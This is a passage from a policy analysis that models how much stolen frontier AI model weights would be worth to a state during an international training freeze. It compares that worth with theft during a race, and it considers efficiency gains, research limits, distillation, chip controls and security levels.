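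A copy can also be valued by the cost of training an equal model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which the computation spent on training levels off at about what GPT-4 needed, while the computation spent on running models grows a hundredfold. Stealing weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which had been falling by about a factor of four each year, and the thief would still have to pay the much larger cost of running it. The cost of training an equal model limits what the copy is worth to a thief who is free to train one, but a freeze removes that limit by making the training illegal.

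Running costs lower the payoff if the stolen copy costs more to run than the thief's own models. If the extra cost cancels out two points of capability each month, the payoff from a theft at the start of a 24-month freeze falls from 233 to 172 point-months. The factor by which the freeze multiplies the payoff still rises, to ten, because the same cost removes a larger share of the payoff in a race.

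The seven-month lag is an average, and the gap on the day of the freeze may be quite different. A 24-month freeze starting on the day Claude Fable 5 came out would have been worth about 214 point-months to a Chinese thief before training resumed, compared with 125 if it had started five weeks later, after Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as putting the American lead at six to nine months. For a 24-month freeze, the factor is nine with a six-month lead and 6.3 with a nine-month lead. If developers had cut off all drafting before the freeze and the lag had grown to 13.5 months, the factor would fall to 4.6, but the payoff would more than double, to about 502 point-months.

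The lag may also shrink once training resumes. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower needs to reach the frozen frontier after it resumes training. It needs 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If the seven-month lag shrank in proportion, the total of 233 point-months would fall by about 15. The reduction is small because most of the payoff comes from the freeze itself.

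For a two-year freeze, discounting future benefits changes little. A discount rate of 10% a year lowers the factor from 7.9 to 7.2, and even at 50% it is about five. For longer freezes, leaving out discounting soon gives implausibly high factors. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, which gives a factor of 18 if the lag is still seven months. The freeze in the draft by Scher and colleagues could last decades, and 20 years would give a factor of about 70. With discounting at 10% a year, even a permanent freeze would give only about 35.

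*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines when developers should publish weights. A formula in the paper implies that having a capability now instead of waiting for a substitute is worth 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which substitutes arrive and ρ is the discount rate. If the average wait is seven months and the discount rate is 10% a year, immediate access is worth about 6.6 months of use. If a freeze prevented any substitute from ever arriving, λ would be zero and access would be worth ten years of use, limited only by the thief's discount rate.

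The thief also can't be sure how long a freeze will last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades. The risk of collapse works much like a discount rate. If a two-year freeze has a 10% annual risk of collapsing, its expected length is about 22 months, and the factor is again 7.2.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. A thief who counted only on the notice period would expect a factor of about 2.1. The same thief would expect 4.4 under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires 12 months' notice.

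The least realistic assumption may be that the thief steals a model but otherwise obeys the treaty. If the thief's country would have trained in secret anyway, the freeze in effect pauses only the leader. The country's own models keep improving, so the stolen copy is worth about 30 point-months, or 44 with drafting, rather than 233. The theft would mainly spare the country a secret training run that inspectors might discover.

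Such a thief could also use the copy to help build a model better than the frozen frontier. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, argues that the higher the level at which a pause stops training, the more help of this kind a rogue developer gets, and so the less time it needs to reach dangerous capabilities. The payoff measure omits this help because it compares the copy only with the thief's other models.

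Gan's figures suggest that the thief might still make slow progress. At equal capability, it gets no more diffusion from the leader, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would need about 19 months of secret training to build a lead as large as the one it faced before the theft. Without the theft, it would need 12 months just to catch up.

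### One theft in a freeze or lasting access in a race

A thief who wants to stay near the frontier during a race has to keep stealing. Each theft is worth at most 30 point-months, so it takes eight thefts, spaced seven months apart over more than four years, to match one theft during a 24-month freeze. Stealing more often brings diminishing returns, since each new copy replaces one that was still useful. Over two years, four thefts six months apart would be worth about 117 point-months, while 15 thefts, one every seven weeks, would be worth only about 198.

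Lasting access to the developer's network would be worth more. A thief who could copy every new model as soon as it was finished would keep the full advantage of gL for as long as the access lasted. Over D months that adds up to gLD, and the last copy adds another gL²/2. The total equals the payoff from a single theft at the start of a D-month freeze. A two-year freeze therefore gives a thief who gets in once the same advantage as two years of undetected access during a race. The SolarWinds hackers had access for about 14 months, which in this model would be worth about 148 point-months.

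The equivalence holds for the thief's advantage over its own models and for parity with the leader, but not for absolute capability. After two years of access, the thief would have a model 29 points better than the one it started with in a race, but the same model in a freeze. A state that wanted AI to do things no current model can do would therefore gain more from the race.

Discovering the theft also helps the developer less in a freeze. In a race, a developer that shuts out an intruder prevents further copying, and the copies already taken lose their value within months. The thief would still get the full 233 point-months in a freeze, even if the developer shut them out the next day.

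## What still wears away a stolen model's value under a training cap

The estimates above assume that nobody's models improve during a freeze. A cap on training computation doesn't guarantee this, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. At the rates researchers have measured, models trained under the MIRI cap could match the old frontier in 18 months to six years. A stolen model would then have no advantage over them. But the MIRI draft also restricts the research that produces better methods. If that restriction works, the stolen model keeps its lead for as long as the treaty lasts.

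### The 500-fold gap

Researchers measure progress in training efficiency by how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP next year will produce a model as good as one that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP today. The gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Suppose the best model when the treaty takes effect took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The cap is 10^24 FLOP, so permitted training would have to become 500 times more efficient to match it. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 500 / ln r years.

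Published estimates of r range from three to 60. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put it at about three, using models from 2012 to 2023 and looking only at pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind Epoch's index, gives a main estimate of six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median line implies a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies 60.

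| Yearly gain in efficiency | Models behind the estimate | Years to close a 500-fold gap | Most a theft could be worth (multiple of the race payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 5.7 | 17 |
| 6 times | Up to 2025, mostly pre-training | 3.5 | 10 |
| 16 times | 2023 to 2025, median | 2.2 | 6 |
| 60 times | 2023 to 2025, weighted average | 1.5 | 4 |

The last column extends the earlier payoff calculation to a treaty with no end date. Permitted models reduce the value of the theft only once they overtake the thief's own pre-treaty models, which are just seven months behind the stolen one. The calculation assumes that index points rise with the logarithm of the product of computation and efficiency, and that training computation grew by a factor of 4.1 a year before the treaty. If efficiency triples each year, permitted models pass the thief's own after 4.3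 years and the stolen one 16 months later. The theft is then worth at most 17 times as much as in a race, however long the treaty lasts. Without efficiency gains, a 20-year freeze made it worth about 70 times as much.

For a two-year freeze, gains of three or six times a year don't change the payoff, because permitted models don't overtake the thief's own in time. A gain of 60 times a year would cut it by about half, from 233 point-months to 114.

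### How far to trust the rates

The uncertainty within each estimate is about as large as the differences between them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, who worked on two of these estimates, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for the threefold figure. The sixfold figure ranges from two to 50 depending on the model family. The MIRI post forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval of two to 200. Ho's best guess is ten, which would close the gap in 2.7 years. At the ends of his 80% interval, two and 50, closing it would take nine years and 1.6 years respectively.

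Developers publish too little about their training computation for anyone to make much better estimates. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year. Developers also tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

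*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, notes that three sources agree on a factor of roughly three or four. But one of the three is a guess by Amodei, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

The higher figures may be more relevant to a treaty than to a forecast of the frontier. They measure how little computation developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, which is what developers under a cap would be trying to do. Distillation helps with this. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT and needed only 3% as much training computation. A saving of that size would cut the computation needed by a factor of 33, leaving a factor of 15 to make up. That saving may not carry over to frontier models, and the treaty might not allow distillation, because runs above 10^22 FLOP can use only approved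 techniques and the draft regulates methods of generating training data.

### Would progress continue without bigger training runs?

All these rates come from years in which training runs kept growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the progress depended on that growth. They took a small transformer (the design behind almost all current language models), removed its improvements one by one and measured the extra computation it needed. The improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Others from the literature multiplied that gain by less than 10, so the total gain at small scale was under 100 times. Earlier work had put the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times.

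Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, part of what looked like the discovery of better methods came from developers using an existing method in larger runs. Two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

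A cap stops this kind of gain. If the remaining progress were less than 100-fold over 11 years, it would average at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold gap would take nearly 15 years to close.

The evidence for such a slow rate is thin. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI cap, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which is a major source of progress and perhaps the largest, according to Epoch's essay. Epoch also notes that capabilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation.

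In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much computation researchers need to find better methods. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation the original experiments used. Researchers could have made about half of the innovations with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

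Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The computation used to develop a typical innovation grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. That equals the MIRI cap, although the cap applies to each training run, while Barnett's figure covers all the experiments in a paper combined.

Large-scale tests would also matter less under a cap. Developers now need to know whether a method still works at the frontier, and many methods that look good in small experiments don't. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, a method only has to work at that scale, and developers could test it there. One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as 500 such tests. With a cap and no other restriction, efficiency would probably improve more slowly than it does now, but it would not stop improving. The gap seems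 more likely to close in five to ten years than in 18 months, unless distillation closes most of it.

### Why the draft restricts research as well

Scher and colleagues don't think a training cap can last without restrictions on research, though they write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, the largest cluster of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. That limit starts at 16 H100s in their draft and would fall below a single H100 in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

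They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Researchers could also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computation, and a cap in FLOP would then restrain very little. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, similarly concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

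The progress that would undermine the cap would also make stolen weights obsolete, so a treaty that restricts it makes existing weights more worth stealing. Stopping it completely would bring back the full payoffs of the earlier calculation. Even a partly successful restriction would help the thief. If it reduced the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.7, the 500-fold gap would take about 12 years to close instead of 5.7.

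The draft's technical body could lower the cap, which would have the same effect as restricting research. If it cut the cap to a third each time efficiency tripled, permitted models would not improve, and the stolen model would keep its lead even though research had continued.

Some research might well continue despite the restriction. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of, but they accept that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. A state that secretly developed one would have less use for a stolen model. Its breach of the treaty may also be harder for inspectors to detect than an illegal training run.

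### Post-training, tools and old knowledge

The draft allows post-training of existing models up to 10^23 FLOP, which is small next to the original training but can still improve a model a lot. According to Epoch AI, single post-training innovations have typically been worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. Better tools help too, such as software that lets a model search documents, run code and check its own work.

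New techniques don't necessarily make a stolen model less valuable, and they can make it more useful. A technique that improves the owner's copy should also improve the thief's copy and the thief's own models, so the gaps between them should stay about the same. The stolen model falls behind the owner's copy only if the owner keeps the techniques secret or the thief can't apply them.

The reporting rules give the owner some advantage. Above 10^22 FLOP, the advance report has to include the training code and data, and inspectors work on site. An owner could accept that and use the full 10^23 FLOP. A thief would have to show the stolen weights to inspectors from the country it stole them from, so it would presumably stay below 10^22 FLOP or hide the run.

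That would still be enough to keep the model's knowledge fairly current. A model's training data contains nothing about later events, so after a few years of a freeze the model would lack information about new software, laws and governments. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens, roughly the length of 12,000 books. The thief could also give the model recent documents. Outdated knowledge is a nuisance for everyone who relies on pre-treaty models, including the owner, and it does little to close the gap between one such model and another.

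### Open-weight models

A stolen model loses its value most abruptly when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Many existing models above the cap are open-weight, as Scher and colleagues note, and would stay in use. They set a minimum level of capability that any thief could get for free. Before a freeze, that minimum rises every few months.

Under a freeze, the level of the best published model rises only when a developer publishes a model it trained earlier. This could easily happen. A Chinese developer that finished a model shortly before the deadline might publish it months later. A company that had fallen behind might also publish its best model to take customers from a leader it could no longer overtake by training. If a model equal to the stolen one appeared six months into a two-year freeze, the theft would be worth about 51 point-months instead of 233.

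A treaty could prevent this too. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider limits on open release essential to most plans for a halt, since a dangerous model that anyone can download is very hard to control. The argument is strong for dangerous models, but the limits would also protect a thief's exclusive access to the model it stole, much as the research restrictions would.

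The thief can't be sure of keeping the model to itself. The weights fit on a portable drive, and Barnett notes that even when only a limited group has a model's weights, it is extremely difficult to verify that nobody has made more copies. Someone could steal the model from the thief, or again from the owner, and publish it.

### Defences against a model that no longer changes

A freeze gives defenders time to fix the software flaws that a stolen model could exploit. While training continues, each new model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to start again every few months. Under a freeze, existing models can find only a limited number of flaws in a given piece of software. The model's owner and its customers can search for them openly, using the same model and far more chips than the thief has.

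Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems before AI has helped to secure them all. A freeze that began during that period would let defenders catch up. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every six months (an invented rate), two years of cyber operations with a stolen model would be worth about as much as eight months with no flaws fixed.

Because the owner has the same weights, it can also study how the model tends to plan an intrusion, what traces it leaves and which tricks confuse it. That knowledge stays useful for years under a training cap, whereas it would soon be out of date if developers were racing to train better models. The thief could change some of the model's behavior with a little post-training, but the defenders would still have a good idea of what it can do.

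Adaptation of this kind wouldn't reduce every payoff. New software brings new flaws, and hospitals and power stations often run old systems that nobody updates. Scher and colleagues also think an adequate defence against some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may not be feasible. An agency that uses the stolen model to sort intercepted messages or help its engineers loses nothing when other people patch their software. For a state thief, defensive adaptation mainly reduces the value of cyber operations, the use that benefited least from a freeze.

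### Limits on chips

A shortage of chips limits how much a thief can do with a stolen model but doesn't make the model worse. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Some of the proposed controls wouldn't hinder a thief. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours restricting the flow of data between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let each group run a model efficiently. To stop a thief from using large data centres, inspectors would have to check which models the chips were running.

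If inspectors did check, the thief would be left with small hidden clusters, which would struggle with tasks that require long reasoning. The hidden chips would also wear out. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, and the draft would require tracking every new one from the factory, so in a long freeze the thief could run out of unmonitored chips while the weights were still worth using.

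## Which states would gain most, and how closing other routes shifts effort to theft

A stolen model is worth most to a state that has the chips to run it but no lawful way to get an equal one. In a mutual freeze, China, as the close runner-up in AI, fits that description best. A state with no AI industry would gain almost as many points of capability but could do less with the model. The value of a stolen model depends as much on the alternatives to theft as on the treaty. If American companies stopped Chinese developers from copying their models' outputs, a stolen model would become nearly four times as valuable to China, even if everyone kept training.

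### Five positions under a freeze

The table applies the earlier payoff calculation to a theft on the first day of a 24-month freeze. It assumes that a state without an AI industry can download open-weight models eight points behind the best closed ones.

| State | What it could lawfully use instead | Payoff from theft (point-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Its own better models | 0 |
| Close runner-up bound by the treaty | Its own models, seven months behind | 233 |
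| Bound state far behind | Open-weight models | 218 |
| State outside the treaty that trains at the old pace | New models of its own | 30 |
| State outside the treaty without chips for training | Open-weight models | 218 |

The leader's intelligence services might still want a copy of a rival's best model, to prepare defences or to check whether the rival had secretly trained past the limit. But a spying scandal could end the freeze, which protects the leader's position.

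China could keep running its own models and building products with them, which may be most of what its government wants. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than achieve artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of a year or two and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. Factories might do nearly as well with a model seven months older, though an intelligence service might not.

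Stealing weights would also be risky for China. If the theft were discovered and the treaty collapsed, China would again be racing companies with far more computing power. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, so the US government could retaliate by cutting off the supply.

For a bound state that had only its own models and was three years behind, a theft would be worth about 1,800 point-months. Open-weight models, which it can download for free, remove nearly nine tenths of that value. These models have also been getting closer to the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese ones four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

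Such a state would struggle to use a stolen model widely. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares computing power to factories, where a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product but not many copies. The state might be able to run a stolen model for a ministry but not across its economy. MIRI proposes offering member states access to the coalition's chips for socially beneficial uses, and a state caught stealing could lose that access.

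A state outside the treaty may lawfully train AI models, so MIRI's plan is to deny it chips. Without large numbers of them, it could neither train frontier models in a reasonable time nor run existing ones at a competitive cost. A stolen model would then be worth as much to it as to a treaty member far behind in AI, and it could also lawfully train the copy further or use it for AI research. The plan calls for punishing any state "credibly moving towards" superintelligence, first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. But quietly running a stolen model might not trigger the harsher measures, and the state would already face trade restrictions for staying out. It would therefore have less to lose by stealing than any member, though probably also less chance of success.

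### Chips and copied answers

Chinese developers now get most of what they gain from American AI by routes other than stealing weights. They buy chips that fall just under the export limits, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. They also smuggle chips, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

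Distillation lets Chinese companies do more with the chips they have. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, which targeted coding and the use of software tools. By September, Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. 80,000 Hours puts Alibaba's share at over 151 million in three months.

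Anthropic decided which exchanges to count as distillation, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. But the practice is well documented. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review shows that distillation has spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

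Distilled models don't match their originals, as the White House said in an April memo accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale copying (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). But a developer can choose questions for the original model that target particular skills, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, so a developer that mainly wants a good coding model may get much of what the weights would provide.

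### How much copying is worth

In the estimate mentioned earlier, which ChinaTalk reports, the Institute for Progress starts from the 16-fold American advantage in computing power, a figure that already counts what Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute infers an American lead of about 13 months from how capabilities have risen with computing power. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

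The first step is easy to check roughly. If training computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and efficiency by a factor of three, as some estimates above suggest, effective computation takes just over 13 months to grow 16-fold. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a 16-fold advantage is a lead of only nine months, and copying has to explain only about two of those months.

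The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five. By the institute's scaling, a ratio of five would produce a lead of eight months, which would leave almost nothing for copying to explain. The ratio between companies is probably the better guide to today's models, but the Chinese government could pool the country's chips for a single project.

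The evidence for the second step is thin. In one DeepSeek experiment that Hindustan Times describes, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. DeepSeek had full access to its own model's reasoning, whereas a company copying Claude or ChatGPT often lacks full access to theirs. The result also may not carry over to large models doing other work.

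Other estimates are similar, though not all are independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk thinks 6.5 months is too low because distillation is only one form of drafting. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months must reflect a cycle of copying and release, but a steady ratio of computing power would also produce a steady lag.

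If the institute is right and American companies stopped all copying, the Chinese lag would grow from seven months to about 13.5. Because the payoff from theft grows with the square of the lag, stealing a model in a race would then be worth 110 point-months instead of 30. That is more than it would be worth in a six-month mutual freeze with copying still allowed before the freeze began. Qian quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down, but a larger lead also makes theft more valuable.

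### When effort would move to theft

A treaty closes the other routes more completely than export controls do, because a state barred from training frontier models can make little lawful use of smuggled chips or answers copied from other models. But the people who now copy models wouldn't necessarily start stealing them just because the payoff from theft rose.

Companies run the distillation campaigns, but breaking into a well-defended developer to steal weights probably takes an intelligence service. Alibaba can't simply reassign its staff from distillation to theft. The state would have to decide to steal a model and then share it with companies, and sharing it would make discovery more likely.

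IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, so chip controls hinder it as well as ordinary training. The controls push a state towards theft most strongly when it has too few chips to train a frontier model but enough to run one. If they were much tighter, a stolen model would be of little use because the state would have too few chips to run it well.

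Effort would shift to theft only after easier workarounds ran out, and so far they haven't. Just Security notes that Chinese firms have found a new way round each chip restriction, and that banned Claude accounts reappeared within hours under other names. When Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' reasoning, Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data. But ChinaTalk points to resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and to research in which a model learned to reconstruct the hidden reasoning from the question, the answer and a short summary. Customers can also still see the commands a model issues while coding.

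Washington restricted chip rental around late 2026, which offers a first test of whether closing other routes shifts effort to theft. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These responses suggest that developers first accept delays or look for domestic substitutes. They don't rule out theft, which would be much harder to detect than a delayed release.

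Penalties also affect whether a company copies a model's answers or steals its weights. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies treated the distillation campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, a contractual matter. Weight theft is a serious crime, so a company has good reason to prefer copying. That difference may shrink, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to use sanctions and export blacklists against covert industrial-scale distillation, and Just Security recommends both. If the penalties for copying eventually matched those for theft, companies would have less reason to stop at copying.

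The state must also care about being at the frontier. Chan's account of Chinese policy suggests China's leaders might accept a permanent seven-month lag if their models were good enough for industry. They would probably be less willing to accept a lag of 13.5 months, or one they thought had military consequences.

### Models that nobody can buy

Delaying a model's release closes the copying route without slowing research, because nobody can distil a model that is not available to customers. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that delays would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it.

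A wider lead makes theft more attractive. In a race, a copy stolen as soon as training ends starts about nine months ahead of Chinese models and is worth about 49 point-months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released models, a six-month delay would increase that lead to 15 months and the copy's value to 136 point-months. The true figure should be lower, because Chinese developers also do their own research and methods can leak before a model comes out. ChinaTalk mentions both spying and ideas spreading from parties in San Francisco.

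ChinaTalk's conclusion assumes that the weights stay secret. One theft would give a Chinese state agency the model that the delay was meant to keep from it, and if the agency shared the copy with developers, they could distil it with no limit on queries. Delayed release makes the weights more valuable, but it may also make them easier to protect, because a company can keep an unreleased model on fewer machines and give fewer people access to it.

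### If the follower slows too

Dependence on copying also affects what happens if the United States pauses alone. MIRI makes the usual objection that the country in second place "will simply catch up" and carry on. Hindustan Times instead compares China to a water-skier, who can at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI in research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

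Some Chinese executives agree that dependence is dangerous. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that copying Claude could help them catch up with it but was unlikely ever to help them surpass it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it only imitated.

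A developer that is behind can still catch up with one that has paused training. The models already on sale would remain available to copy, so copying could take Chinese developers most of the way to the frontier. Going beyond it would require their own research.

The Institute for Progress estimate gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Copying puts Chinese models 6.5 months ahead of where China's own computing power would. If copying became useless the day the leader stopped, Chinese models would stay at the same level for 6.5 months, until unaided research reached it, and would then need the usual seven months to close the gap. Catching up would take 13.5 months instead of seven, and a theft on the first day would be worth 85 point-months instead of 30. The figure from Gan's model is 44. All of these estimates assume that China's supply of chips keeps growing, and tighter export controls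 would lengthen the delay. Even 85 is far below the 233 point-months for a two-year mutual freeze, so dependence on copying strengthens the case for a unilateral pause without making theft as valuable as a treaty would.

### Pacing as seen from China

Chinese officials have mostly treated pacing as another attempt to hold their country back. After Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry accused American AI executives of provoking confrontation and unfair competition, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing The Washington Post. A column in the state-run Global Times said the real aim was to slow Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance of the technology.

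China's minister of state security, whose ministry runs much of the country's foreign espionage, wrote in an article published that same weekend that some countries use the language of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The passage The Insider quotes doesn't mention pacing, though the outlet presents it as a response to Amodei's proposal. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, The Straits Times reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

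Xiao writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead. An analysis from Fudan University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now help each other detect copying through an industry body founded for safety research, a role that was not part of the body's public agenda.

Amodei's plan gives these critics some support, since it combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. A government that expects a freeze to keep it in second place is more likely to refuse the treaty than to sign and cheat, and if China stayed out, it would still be free to train. If China did sign, perhaps in exchange for chips or under the threat of sanctions, its companies would have to give up training and distillation while American companies kept the better models. Stealing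 an American model would remove that disadvantage without an illegal training run that inspectors could find.

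## Whether a higher payoff means more theft

A freeze could make one theft worth nearly eight times as much, but a state also has to consider its chance of success and what it would lose if caught. Much better security or a heavy enough penalty could cancel out the higher payoff. AI companies can't currently keep out the most capable states reliably. A long freeze would give the companies time to improve their security, but a theft is worth most on the first day, before they've done that.

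### When an attempt is worth making

Stealing model weights is worth attempting when pV > c + qS, where V is the payoff, p is the chance of success, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that the victim identifies the thief, and S is the penalty that would follow. A pause raises V, but the incentive to steal also depends on the other four terms.

By the earlier calculation, a 24-month mutual freeze multiplies V by 7.9. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 40% chance of success while everyone is still training. Its chance would have to fall to about 5% during the freeze to leave the expected gain, pV, unchanged. If better security only halved the chance to 20%, the expected gain would still be nearly four times as large as in a race.

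A higher payoff doesn't add a new thief if a state is already trying to steal the weights. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American AI companies. If he is right, a pause would mainly change how hard those services try.

### What AI companies can keep out

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), which defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

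| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who pick targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
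| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". It expected companies to need help from national security agencies and thought some of the work could take years. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures could stop anyone, while others believed no system would seriously hinder the best state operations. Any figure for p is therefore a guess, even for a company whose security level is known.

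The difference between SL4 and SL5 matters because a state can choose how much effort to put into stealing weights. A reader of *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI companies must do to develop AI safely, objects in a comment to a plan that would stop routine state attacks but not top-priority ones, given how appealing the weights would be. A freeze strengthens this objection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-priority operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In a race, few models would justify an operation of that size.

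The table below uses their upper figure for the cost of a top-priority operation. The other inputs are invented: a routine operation costs $50 million, and one point-month is worth $20 million to the thief. With these inputs, the payoff is $600 million in a race and $4.66 billion in a 24-month freeze. The table leaves out penalties.

| Operation | Chance of success | Expected net gain in a race | Expected net gain in a freeze |
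|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20% | $70 million | $880 million |
| Top-priority | 60% | A loss of $640 million | $1.8 billion |

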